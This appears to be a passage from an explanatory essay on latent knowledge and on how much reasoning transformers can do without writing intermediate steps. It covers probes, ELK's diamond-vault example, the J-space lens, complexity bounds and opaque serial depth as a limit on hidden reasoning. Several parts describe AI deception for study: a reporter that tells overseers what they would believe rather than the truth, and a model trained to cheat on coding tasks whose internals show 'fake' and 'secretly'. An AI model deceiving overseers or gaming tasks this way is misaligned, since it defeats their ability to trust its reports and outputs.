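The probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, so some of this knowledge may come from the labels rather than the model. It can't have learned the test facts directly from the labels, because Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training set. They also dealt with the problem that the lighthouses illustrate. If training shows that A is married to B, then B's marriage to A is not a new fact, so they made sure that nobody who was the subject of a marriage question in one set was the answer to one in the other. Half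 as many training questions worked nearly as well, which also suggests that the probe was learning something general.

They also trained the probe only on questions for which the model's most likely answer was correct. That answer served as the right example. To get a wrong one, they sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, until the model made a mistake. A probe trained on a mixture of questions the model can and can't answer may learn to detect whether the model knows the answer at all, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

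A probe trained this way could learn merely to prefer well-formed names of real people and companies. Every right answer in the training set matched the name in Wikidata, while the wrong ones came from very random sampling, which tends to produce odd answers. The right answers that Gekhman and colleagues added to the test candidates were also Wikidata names, so such a probe would rank them highly without any information about who is married to whom. Adding the right answers to other questions as wrong candidates would control for this. A probe that still preferred the right spouse over somebody else's spouse would have to be using more than the form of a name.

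Training on labels also gave the probe an advantage over the three standard scores, which were not trained. An external function trained on the same 2,000 questions, for instance one that combines the three scores, might close part of the gap, while a better internal function than a linear probe might widen it. The 40% is therefore an estimate for one probe compared with these three scores.

The probe scores a hidden state that the model computes after the answer is in its context, so it tests recognition, as a multiple-choice question does. The reversal curse could therefore explain how a model has "perfect" knowledge of an answer it never produces in 1,000 attempts. The fact would be in the weights, but stored in the opposite direction from the one the question needs.

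### A state that the model uses

An accurate probe shows that a hidden state contains information, but not whether that information affects what the model does. Many philosophers and interpretability researchers therefore add a causal requirement that a state counts as knowledge only if the model uses it.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, bases such a requirement on the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge. Davies placed tacit knowledge between two other ways in which a system can be said to know a rule. An old-fashioned expert system has explicit knowledge, the stronger kind, because it looks up "Paris is the capital of France" in a database and answers from that entry. Mere conformity, the weaker kind, requires only that the system's behaviour fit the rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs may conform equally well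 to a rule about pointed and floppy ears and to one about the shape of pupils, so its answers on ordinary pictures don't determine which rule it uses, if either.

A system has tacit knowledge of a rule when no stored entry states the rule, but some internal structure corresponds to it and causes the behaviour. Davies set three conditions, which are roughly that the structure must have a meaning an observer can describe (Budding calls this "semantic description"), that it must have a form through which it produces its effects ("syntactic structure"), and that the same structure must be at work in every case the rule covers ("causal systematicity"). Davies thought neural networks failed these conditions. Budding argues that transformers can meet them, and that there is preliminary evidence that some do.

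Her main example is an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who changed a model's internal association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to place the tower in Berlin. The model's other answers then changed to match. For example, it wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. This is evidence of causal systematicity, because a single change affected the answers to several different questions. The experiment is weaker evidence about where the original fact was stored, because a strong enough new association might override the old one from somewhere else in the network.

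Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a full test of an internal feature, using one for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responds to descriptions of the bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. A feature for bridges in general would respond to these too, so the test must also check that the feature is specific. This one reaches its highest values only for the Golden Gate Bridge. To show that the feature affects the model's output, the researchers amplified it, and the model began to bring every conversation round to the bridge, even answering a question about the most calorific food at McDonald's with "The Golden Gate Bridge itself."

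The effects of changing a state should also be specific to the fact it holds. If a researcher changes the state that supposedly holds B's birthplace, the answers that depend on the birthplace should change, but the answer about B's profession should not. *Inside-Out* reports no test of this kind for its probe. A researcher could run a fairly simple one by shifting a hidden state along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's own verdict on the answer changes.

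Whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge is a separate dispute. Budding notes that knowledge usually involves concepts, so that knowing the capital of France requires some idea of what a capital is, and a system might have the right kind of causal structure without any such idea. This dispute matters little for what chain-of-thought can draw on, because a later step can use a stored fact only if it affects the model's computation, whatever we call it.

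### A reporter that repeats what people believe

A researcher could use a probe for truth to question a model about things that nobody can check. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, explains why this is hard. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, works out what the security cameras will show after each possible series of actions. In one series, a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The video looks normal, but the predictor may well represent the theft internally, since it had to model the thief to predict the video.

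The owners want to know whether the diamond is still there, so they train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's hidden states and answer questions about the vault. They train it on cases where people can tell the right answer from the video. Two very different reporters would answer all of these cases correctly. One, which the report calls a direct translator, finds the predictor's own representation of the diamond and puts it into words. The other, a human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

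As long as people judge the training cases correctly, the two reporters give identical answers. But when the thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Testing on unseen cases doesn't help, because people have to label those as well. If a few successful thefts are labelled "safe" in the training set, training favours the simulator. Better-informed labellers would catch more thefts, but the same ambiguity remains for any theft they would miss.

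Penalising reporters that do a lot of computation might make the simulator harder to learn, if imitating a person takes more computation than reading off an answer. According to the report, however, the predictor may represent the world in terms very unlike human ones, and translating those into "the diamond is in the vault" could take more computation than imitating the person. The report gives counterexamples of this sort to each training strategy it considers.

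The same doubt applies to any probe that learns from human labels. Gekhman and colleagues took their labels from Wikidata, so a probe for what Wikidata contains would have done as well as a probe for the truth. This hardly matters for spouses and record labels, where Wikidata and the truth nearly always agree. It would matter for questions on which most people are wrong. The causal requirement doesn't remove the doubt. A language model learns to predict what people write, and a representation of what people believe would help it do that, so changing that representation would change its answers too.

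### The contents a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem with a method that needs no labels. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they look for the parts of a hidden state that a model could talk about. Anthropic published the paper in July 2026 with a shorter post, *A global workspace in language models*. Most of the experiments use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

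Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to a hidden state in one layer affects the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. They average this effect over a thousand varied texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state in layer $\ell$ at position $t$. The result is one table of numbers per layer. Multiplying a hidden state by its layer's table and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of the tokens that such a state tends to make the model produce, now or later. The lens also assigns a direction to each token. Pushing a hidden state along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to produce "spider" at some point. The lens is built without labels for what is true, so it can't learn facts from them as the lighthouse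 probe did.

At a given position, only about 25 of these directions are typically active. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of a hidden state that a few of these directions can combine to form. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's hidden states.

To test whether the model's reports depend on the J-space, they asked it to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They had separately recorded a vector for each item from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by its name, and split the vector into the part inside the J-space and the rest. They then swapped the vector of the item the model had in mind for that of another. Across all categories, swapping only the J-space part, about 6–7% of the vector's variation, put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest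 at the same strength did so in 5%, and this effect disappeared when they stopped the new concept from entering the J-space in later layers.

The same part seems to matter when the model works out an answer without writing its steps. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens on the way to that answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 such two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate entity changed the answer to match 70% of the time.

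They repeated this with a conventional probe for each bridge entity, on 90 questions. Exchanging the J-space part of the probe's direction changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Exchanging the other part, which held 85–90% of the variation, did so in only 28%, and in 6% when the J-space stayed fixed. Most of what a probe picks up about a concept may therefore play little part in the reasoning that uses the concept.

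Some information affects the output without passing through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one while it read the question. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model continued a text whose lines had a fixed width. It broke its own lines at about the right place, although no number appeared in the lens and swapping number directions had no effect. When they asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer to 65.

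A model can therefore meet the causal requirement without being able to report the information it uses. The model used the line width when it broke the lines, but the width was not in a form that it could report at that moment. That form can change, since asking the question was enough to bring the number into the J-space. In both experiments the information came from the context, and it is less clear how often facts in the weights behave this way.

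The lens gives only a partial view. It identifies only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not show up at all. It also gives an unstructured list, so a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for facts, since a fact is a relation between things. Gurnee and colleagues also report that they can't make sense of some readings or predict which tasks will use the J-space.

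The lens has nevertheless found things that a model didn't say. It found words such as "fake" and "secretly" in a model that earlier researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks, as the model began to answer ordinary requests for code. The lens comes closer to reading what the predictor represents than a reporter trained on human labels. But it doesn't solve the problem of the diamond, because it finds what the model is disposed to say, and a model that has learned from human writing may be disposed to say what people would believe. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that every plan a model makes must appear in the J-space.

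Gurnee and colleagues also removed Sonnet 4.5's ten most active J-space directions at each position, apart from those for words the model was about to write. Its scores on multiple-choice questions hardly changed. On open trivia questions, which require the model to produce the answer, it scored well below an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and with the heaviest removal it failed nearly all two-hop questions. Its performance on arithmetic word problems dropped much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers take this to mean that the written steps hold the intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to carry in the J-space.

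## How much can a transformer compute before it has to write something down?

A model that answers immediately must compute every intermediate result in a single forward pass. One pass involves billions of arithmetic operations, but most of them run in parallel. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds if each round adds separate pairs at the same time.

Computer scientists describe such work with circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops, in which each gate takes true-or-false values and outputs another. Its size is the number of gates, which measures the total work. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how many rounds the work takes. (In the depth-bounded logics, depth means the number of assumptions nested inside one another.) A transformer is like a very wide and rather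 shallow circuit. A longer text gives each layer more vectors to work on, but the number of layers stays the same.

### Problems that fit a fixed depth

Theorists usually ask which problems a design can solve for inputs of every length. The class TC⁰ contains the problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. These circuits may use AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs "true" if at least a certain number of its inputs are true. AC⁰ is the smaller class of problems that such circuits can solve without threshold gates.

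Some problems in TC⁰ seem to need many successive steps. One is parity, the problem of determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The obvious method is to read the string from left to right and flip a switch at every 1, but a threshold circuit can do it in two rounds. In the first round, separate gates check whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, at least three, and so on. In the second, a gate alternately adds and subtracts the results. If the string has three 1s, the first three gates output 1 and the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the number is odd. With four 1s, the total is 0. Mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute parity.

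*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer that writes no intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place such transformers in this class.

These proofs need a limit on precision, since a single number with unlimited digits could hold unlimited information. They usually assume logarithmic precision, where the number of bits in each number grows with the logarithm of the text's length. That is just enough to represent a position in the text or an average over all of it. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) considered constant precision, which is closer to the 16- or 32-bit numbers of real models. They proved that transformers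 with constant precision stay within AC⁰, so they cannot compute parity once the string is long enough.

Li and colleagues also found a gap in the earlier proofs. Those proofs assume that the computer adds a long list of numbers exactly and rounds once at the end, but real hardware rounds after every addition. Li and colleagues showed that the TC⁰ bound still holds with this repeated rounding for fixed-point numbers of logarithmic precision, but left open whether it holds for floating-point numbers, which models use.

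### Five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and each instruction swaps the cups in two positions. Keeping track of the cups is probably harder than computing parity.

| Instruction | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap positions 2 and 4 | B D C A E |
| Swap positions 1 and 5 | E D C A B |
| Swap positions 2 and 3 | E C D A B |

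A model that writes down the arrangement after every swap repeats one small step. It finds the latest arrangement and the next instruction, then applies the instruction to the arrangement. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so each could be a single token. Once the model has written the token for "B D C A E", it no longer needs the first two instructions. A thousand swaps take a thousand steps, but no forward pass has to be deeper than the others. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting a result's depth to 0 by writing it back into the input.

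A model that must answer immediately has to combine all the swaps in one pass. Counting how often each swap occurs doesn't help, because the order matters. If the first two instructions above trade places, the result is D A C B E.

In 1986 David Barrington proved that combining rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹. Circuits for NC¹ have gates with at most two inputs, and their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If NC¹ contains anything that TC⁰ does not, no transformer within the TC⁰ bound can track the cups through sequences of every length without writing. (With four cups or fewer, constant depth is enough, even though the order of the swaps still matters.)

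Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and Sabharwal list other problems as out of reach, such as deciding whether a network of one-way streets connects two points, but these limits also depend on unproved conjectures that TC⁰ differs from some larger class. Only the limit on computing parity with constant precision is fully proved.

Even if the conjecture is right, a transformer could still handle many inputs of realistic length. Two successive swaps combine into one rearrangement, whatever order the cups were in before. A model could therefore combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps would take 10 rounds and a million would take 20. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, cite a proof by Bingbin Liu and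 colleagues that this works for any machine with a fixed number of states, if the transformer's depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If each round needs only a layer or two, a model with a few dozen layers is deep enough for a thousand swaps.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. With written steps, the models solved the task. Written steps also give a model more to learn from, so they trained another version to predict the partial results at earlier positions without being able to read them back. It failed too, so the benefit came from having the results in the context.

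The test was somewhat artificial for the models with written steps. The researchers supplied the correct steps so far and checked whether the model predicted every next one, instead of letting it continue from its own mistakes. This makes the test faster to run. It is also strict in one respect, because a model fails if it gets any step wrong, even if it could still have reached the right answer.

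### How many steps are enough?

Merrill and Sabharwal's main theorem relates written tokens to the running time of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Let $n$ be the length of the input and $t(n)$ the number of tokens the transformer may write before it answers. Then

$$\text{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\text{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2).$$

Here $\text{TIME}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t(n)$ steps, and $\text{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set that some transformer can solve with about $t(n)$ written tokens. The tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors. The left side holds because each token can record one step of the machine, much as each token recorded one arrangement of the cups. The right side holds because a computer can simulate the transformer in time that grows with the square of the text's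 length, since every new token may depend on all earlier ones.

The consequences depend on how fast the number of tokens grows. The middle column of the table ignores constant factors.

| Written tokens | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What they add |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 10 | Little or nothing |
| Linear | 1,000 | Any machine with a fixed number of states, including the five cups |
| Quadratic | 1,000,000 | Whether one-way streets connect two points, among other problems |
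| Any fixed power of $n$ | Depends on the power | Exactly the class P |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running so many forward passes of a large model would often be impractical.

The left side of the theorem, unlike the right, also needs a slightly idealised transformer. Attention must average equally over the positions with the highest score, each position must attend only to earlier positions and not to itself, and the layers need a slightly more general form of normalisation than usual.

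Writing ten tokens adds almost nothing to what a transformer can compute on a thousand-token input. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of tokens helps. Li and colleagues explain why so few tokens add so little in the fixed-precision transformers they study. If each token is one of two symbols, ten tokens can form only 1,024 sequences. A circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. This takes more gates but only constant depth. A thousand tokens can form $2^{1000}$ sequences, far too many to try.

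Li and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem for circuits. With constant precision and $T$ written tokens, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with $T$ gates can, however deep the circuit. Each token gives the value of one gate. At each position, extra numbers identify the next gate and the two earlier values it needs, so the model only has to fetch those values and combine them. These numbers can differ with input length, so the theorem allows a different model for each length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal use one model for all lengths.

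There is no point at which further written steps stop helping. For any budget $r(n)$ that is at least $n$ and reasonably well-behaved, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that

$$\text{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \text{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

for every $\varepsilon > 0$. For instance, about $n^{1.01}$ tokens solve some problem that about $n$ tokens cannot. This result needs no unproven conjecture, because it builds on a 1965 theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time. Combining that theorem with a transformer's ability to imitate a Turing machine, and the reverse, shows that $n^9$ tokens achieve more than $n$. To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues add blank symbols to the input. This makes the same number of written tokens a smaller budget relative to the input's length. If $n^{1.01}$ tokens were no better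 than $n$, repeating this trick would show that $n^9$ tokens were no better either. The proof doesn't identify an everyday problem that needs the extra tokens.

### A thousand dots

Suppose the model writes a dot after each swap instead of the arrangement. The dots are all the same, so a later pass gets no information about the cups from reading them, but they give the model more positions to compute at. In layer 5, the vector at one dot can depend on what layer 4 computed at all the earlier dots, but not on anything from layer 6, so even a thousand dots make the computation wider but not deeper.

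London and Kanade showed that if the number of padding tokens can grow polynomially with the input's length, transformers with logarithmic precision can compute exactly the functions in TC⁰, and those with constant precision can compute exactly the functions in AC⁰. In their construction, each padding token represents a gate or a wire in a circuit, and two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer. The first copies values along the wires, and the second combines them at the gates.

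London and Kanade proved that padding lets constant-precision transformers compute more, at least when the weights may differ for each input length. They couldn't prove this for logarithmic precision, because that would require showing that certain TC⁰ problems need large circuits, which is a long-standing open problem. They also proved that padding can't replace layers, because however many layers a constant-precision transformer has, one with enough additional layers can compute more, even if both have plenty of padding.

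London and Kanade then trained two-layer transformers to compute the parity of up to 300 bits. Without padding, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits, while models with as many padding tokens as bits did much better. No model learned the task from the final answers alone. The padded models also learned to predict whether the string had at least one 1, at least two, and so on, while the unpadded models learned to predict the parity of the string so far. They used different extra labels because only the last position in an unpadded model can attend to the whole string. Some of the gap in accuracy could come from this difference in labels.

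These results agree with the experiment in which Wei and colleagues replaced written reasoning with dots and found no benefit. They don't rule out a benefit from such filler when the task has a parallel solution, or when there is hardly anything to derive, as in Gekhman and Herzig's recall experiments.

### Counting operations in Gemma 3

The theorems describe families of transformers as the input grows. For a particular model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed counting the basic operations on the longest path through its computation. An operation may combine two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number. All numbers have the same fixed precision. Counting layers would have required deciding whether a normalisation step is a layer, and whether attention should count for more than a simple multiplication.

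For a network that has $S$ weights and computes the function $f_\theta$, they define

$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{Length}(P),$$

where $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute $f_\theta$ and whose size is at most polynomial in $S$, and $P$ over the paths through each circuit. The depth is thus the length of the longest path in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size. Without the limit on size, a huge table with the right output for every possible input would make almost any computation look shallow.

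Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth by first marking certain points in the computation as interpretable. For an ordinary language model, these are the prompt tokens and the tokens it writes. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth needed to compute any marked point from the marked points before it. A model that writes 1,000 tokens may do a computation 1,000 passes long, but its opaque serial depth is that of one pass. They designed the measure for judging how much reasoning could stay hidden from a reader, but it measures only computation, not whether a reader can follow the text.

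Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. All four units do this at the same time, so the depth is 2.
- In the second layer, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (depth 1), adds the products in pairs (depth 2) and applies ReLU (depth 1). This adds 4.
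- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (depth 1) and adds the products (depth 2), for another 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. This is an upper bound, as are the figures for Google's Gemma 3 models, because finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually intractable. In the table, $T$ is the length of the text in tokens.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
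| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | $6036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | $8482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 169. The other four attend to the whole text, up to about 32,000 tokens, and each has a depth of 181. With another 48 operations at the beginning and end of the pass, the total depth is 4,490. Much of the depth within a layer comes from adding up long lists. For example, a vector in this model has 1,152 numbers, and adding them in pairs takes 11 rounds. A depth of 4,490 therefore amounts to far fewer than 4,490 steps of reasoning, and nobody knows how many of these operations one hop requires.

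In general, for a transformer with $L$ layers and vectors of $D$ numbers, opaque serial depth grows as

$$O(L(\log T + \log D)).$$

Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 operations to the bound for the smallest Gemma model, whereas the bound would nearly double if the model had twice as many layers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program to automate the count, which gives bounds about 28% higher because it misses some shortcuts. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and got a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that this design probably reduces depth. But the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and a text length of 512 tokens, while Gemma had 48 layers and 128,000 tokens, so comparing the two bounds doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

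### The same model at 1,954

Sheffield and colleagues proposed a variant of the measure, which Redwood Research calls NLS depth, in a 2026 document for the nonprofit that also discusses the newer designs with hidden loops. One change is that a written token can interrupt the count only if the model first learned its meaning from human text or similar material, so new symbols that the model develops during training for hidden reasoning would not interrupt it.

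The other change concerns the operations. A gate may compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit may have up to $10^{26}$ gates. Multiplying two numbers by fixed weights, adding them and applying ReLU then takes one operation, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues count three. For Gemma 3 1B, Redwood Research obtains a bound of 1,954. It also gives an approximate formula for standard transformers:

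$$L \cdot (4\lceil \log_2 D \rceil + \lceil \log_2 T \rceil + 17).$$

For Gemma 3 1B this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, which is close to the detailed count. The figures 4,490 and 1,954 are for the same model under different counting rules, so depths are comparable only if they were counted by the same rules.

Redwood Research found no open chain-of-thought model with an NLS depth above 17,000. It estimates that, if past trends continue, the depth of the largest ordinary transformers will double only every three to four years, because developers mostly make models wider and let them write more.

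A high depth may also come from trivial work. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, each of the 61 layers performs two repeated normalisations, and each normalisation adds about 100 to the depth. Together they add 12,200, although each handles just 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned. Redwood Research considers this a flaw in its definition of depth.

### Longer computations between words

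All these bounds assume that a later layer can affect an earlier one only through a written token. Some designs drop this restriction. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. If it repeats the entire pass $k$ times, its opaque serial depth is about $k$ times as large. Designs such as COCONUT feed a hidden vector back into the network in place of a word, and 1,000 of these latent thoughts make the depth 1,000 times that of a single pass. A memory that stores vectors from one conversation for use in the next removes the bound, because each conversation can build on the results of the last.

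Recurrent networks, which pass a hidden state from each token to the next, have a depth of order $(L + T)\log D$. This depth grows linearly with the text's length, whereas an ordinary transformer's grows only with the logarithm of the length. But a hidden state doesn't always allow long computations. Mamba, a recent recurrent design, normally updates its state one token at a time, but its updates are simple enough that a computer can combine them in pairs, as with the cup swaps, and get the same result in far fewer rounds. Redwood Research therefore assigns it only a moderately greater depth than a comparable transformer.

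For looped models, the number of loops doesn't always determine the depth either. Suppose the first loop at each token can read what the fifth loop computed at the previous token. Each token's loops can then build on the previous token's, so the depth grows with the length of the text, even though no token gets more than five loops and the written tokens could all be dots.

### Room for a computation and finding it

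A theorem about what transformers can compute shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training on text will find them. London and Kanade make this point about padding, and their own models needed special labels even to learn parity. Written steps have the same problem, because Li and colleagues gave their models a chain of steps that was known to work, while a model facing a new kind of problem also has to choose which steps to write.

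The proofs also assume that every written token is correct. If a model tracks each swap correctly 99.9% of the time, it gets through a thousand swaps without an error in about 37% of attempts. A longer sampled chain of thought therefore adds chances for error as well as computation.

An upper bound on depth is also only a loose guide to what a particular model does. It rules out computations that are too long, but the weights may not implement a computation that fits within the bound, or the facts it needs may be in the wrong layers, like B's birthplace in the invented question about A's spouse. In that case, thousands more operations wouldn't help unless they included another place to look up the fact.

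Questions with two or three hops are also too short for the limits of TC⁰ to apply. Those limits concern problems in which the number of successive steps grows with the input. If the conjecture is right, a fixed-depth transformer fails to track the five cups only because the list of swaps can be arbitrarily long, whereas the number of hops in these questions is fixed. When a model with dozens of layers can answer "Who is A's spouse?" and "In which city was B born?" but not the combined question, the explanation has to come from how it learned and stored the facts.

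## Which facts can models derive without writing the intermediate step?

Whether a model can answer a two-hop question without writing the intermediate step depends on what it has learned. Researchers test this by asking for each fact separately and then for the combination, with and without written steps. For example, they might ask who performed the song "Imagine" (John Lennon), who John Lennon's spouse was (Yoko Ono), and who the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" was. If a model answers the first two questions correctly but answers the third correctly only when allowed to write first, the written step enabled it to combine the two facts.

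A correct answer to the combined question is harder to interpret. "Imagine" and Yoko Ono appear together in many articles, so a model may link the song to her without looking up the performer. It may also guess. When the answer is a country, "the United States" will often be right regardless of the rest of the question.

### Removing the shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test designed to exclude both possibilities. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States, which is also where she was born. The question is not a useful test, because a model that only associates her with the United States would answer it correctly.

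They started with about 100,000 questions and searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora. They dropped a question if any name for the first entity appeared in the same document as any name for the answer, which left 7,232 questions. They also avoided first entities whose names reveal the bridge entity, such as the University of Washington in a question about a university's country.

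The other checks depended on the model. They deleted the name from each question, so that it asked about the year "the person" was born, and excluded the question if the model still gave the right answer. They also excluded cases where the model wrote out the bridge entity or listed several candidate answers. The score, which they call latent composability, is the share of the remaining questions that the model gets right, among those for which it knows both single facts:

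$$\text{latent composability} = \frac{\text{both single facts and the combined answer right}}{\text{both single facts right}}.$$

Without the controls, scores on the same types of questions were about three times as high. For 85% of the questions in an older test about celebrities, the subject and answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public corpus.

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. The two best, both from 2024, scored as follows without written steps:

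| Bridge entity | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

With written steps, GPT-4o scored 92.8% overall, and the type of bridge entity made much less difference. Almost no question was answered correctly without written steps but incorrectly with them.

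The overall silent scores are mostly scores for years, because 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge. The same models would have scored far higher on a set with equal numbers of each type. The country score is also limited, because it comes from at most 166 questions, all of which ask for a national anthem, a country code or a founding year. But it held up when Yang and colleagues searched Google for pages that mention both the first entity and the answer.

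They suspect that models do well with countries because people often state facts about a country together, or already combined. Another possible reason is that hidden states may not clearly separate neighbouring years. A slight preference for 1984 over 1983 and 1985 is enough for a model to write "1984", but may not be enough for it to look up what happened that year. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it is consistent with a check on Mistral 7B, a small open model, in which the bridge entity was readable from the hidden states more often when it was a country.

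### Two facts that the model has never seen together

Searching public documents can't rule out that a commercial model saw an answer in training. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing facts about 693 groups of two people and a city. In one group, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on questions and answers about these people.

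For 450 of the groups, the training data included the single facts and the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without the intermediate step. From these examples, the models could learn to do two lookups in a row. For the other 243 groups, the models saw only the single facts, in separate documents. Each question and answer appeared in 30 wordings, for a total of 68,580 training examples. The test was the two-hop question about the 243 groups.

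All four models learned the individual facts. They mostly answered the two-hop questions correctly when they named the spouse first, as in "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing". When they had to name the city without naming the spouse first, accuracy was no better than chance.

Accuracy can miss partial success, since a model may give the right city a raised probability without ranking it first. So Balesni and colleagues also measured the probability the two open models gave the right answer. Throughout training, it was about the same as for a city taken at random from the other test answers. Leaving the worked examples out of the training data made the models less accurate when they wrote the intermediate step, but when they didn't write it, they were at chance with any mixture of training data.

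### Success under easier conditions

Llama 3 8B did answer some of the two-hop questions without writing the intermediate step when the two facts were in the same training document. Adding details about the couple's height and hobbies between the two facts barely lowered accuracy, but adding facts about three other couples lowered it more, and facts about ten brought it back to chance.

This success may involve no derivation. If "Showing" regularly follows "Russ" within a document, training can link the two directly, as it may have linked "Imagine" to Yoko Ono. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. If they are right, Yang and colleagues were controlling for a real effect.

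Llama 3 8B also had some success without further training when the prompt contained both facts among those for ten other groups, so the model could read them instead of retrieving them from its weights. But even joining two facts from a prompt is not easy for a model of this size. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests this with a prompt that gives three birth years, says who was born in the same year as whom, and asks for a year that takes one extra step to find. Guessing scores 33.3%. Among models trained for the study on up to a trillion tokens, only the transformers with 8 billion weights beat guessing. They scored about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of other text removed most of that advantage. Qwen3 was trained on far more text, 36 trillion tokens, so this result is evidence that the ability develops late in training, not that models can't learn it.

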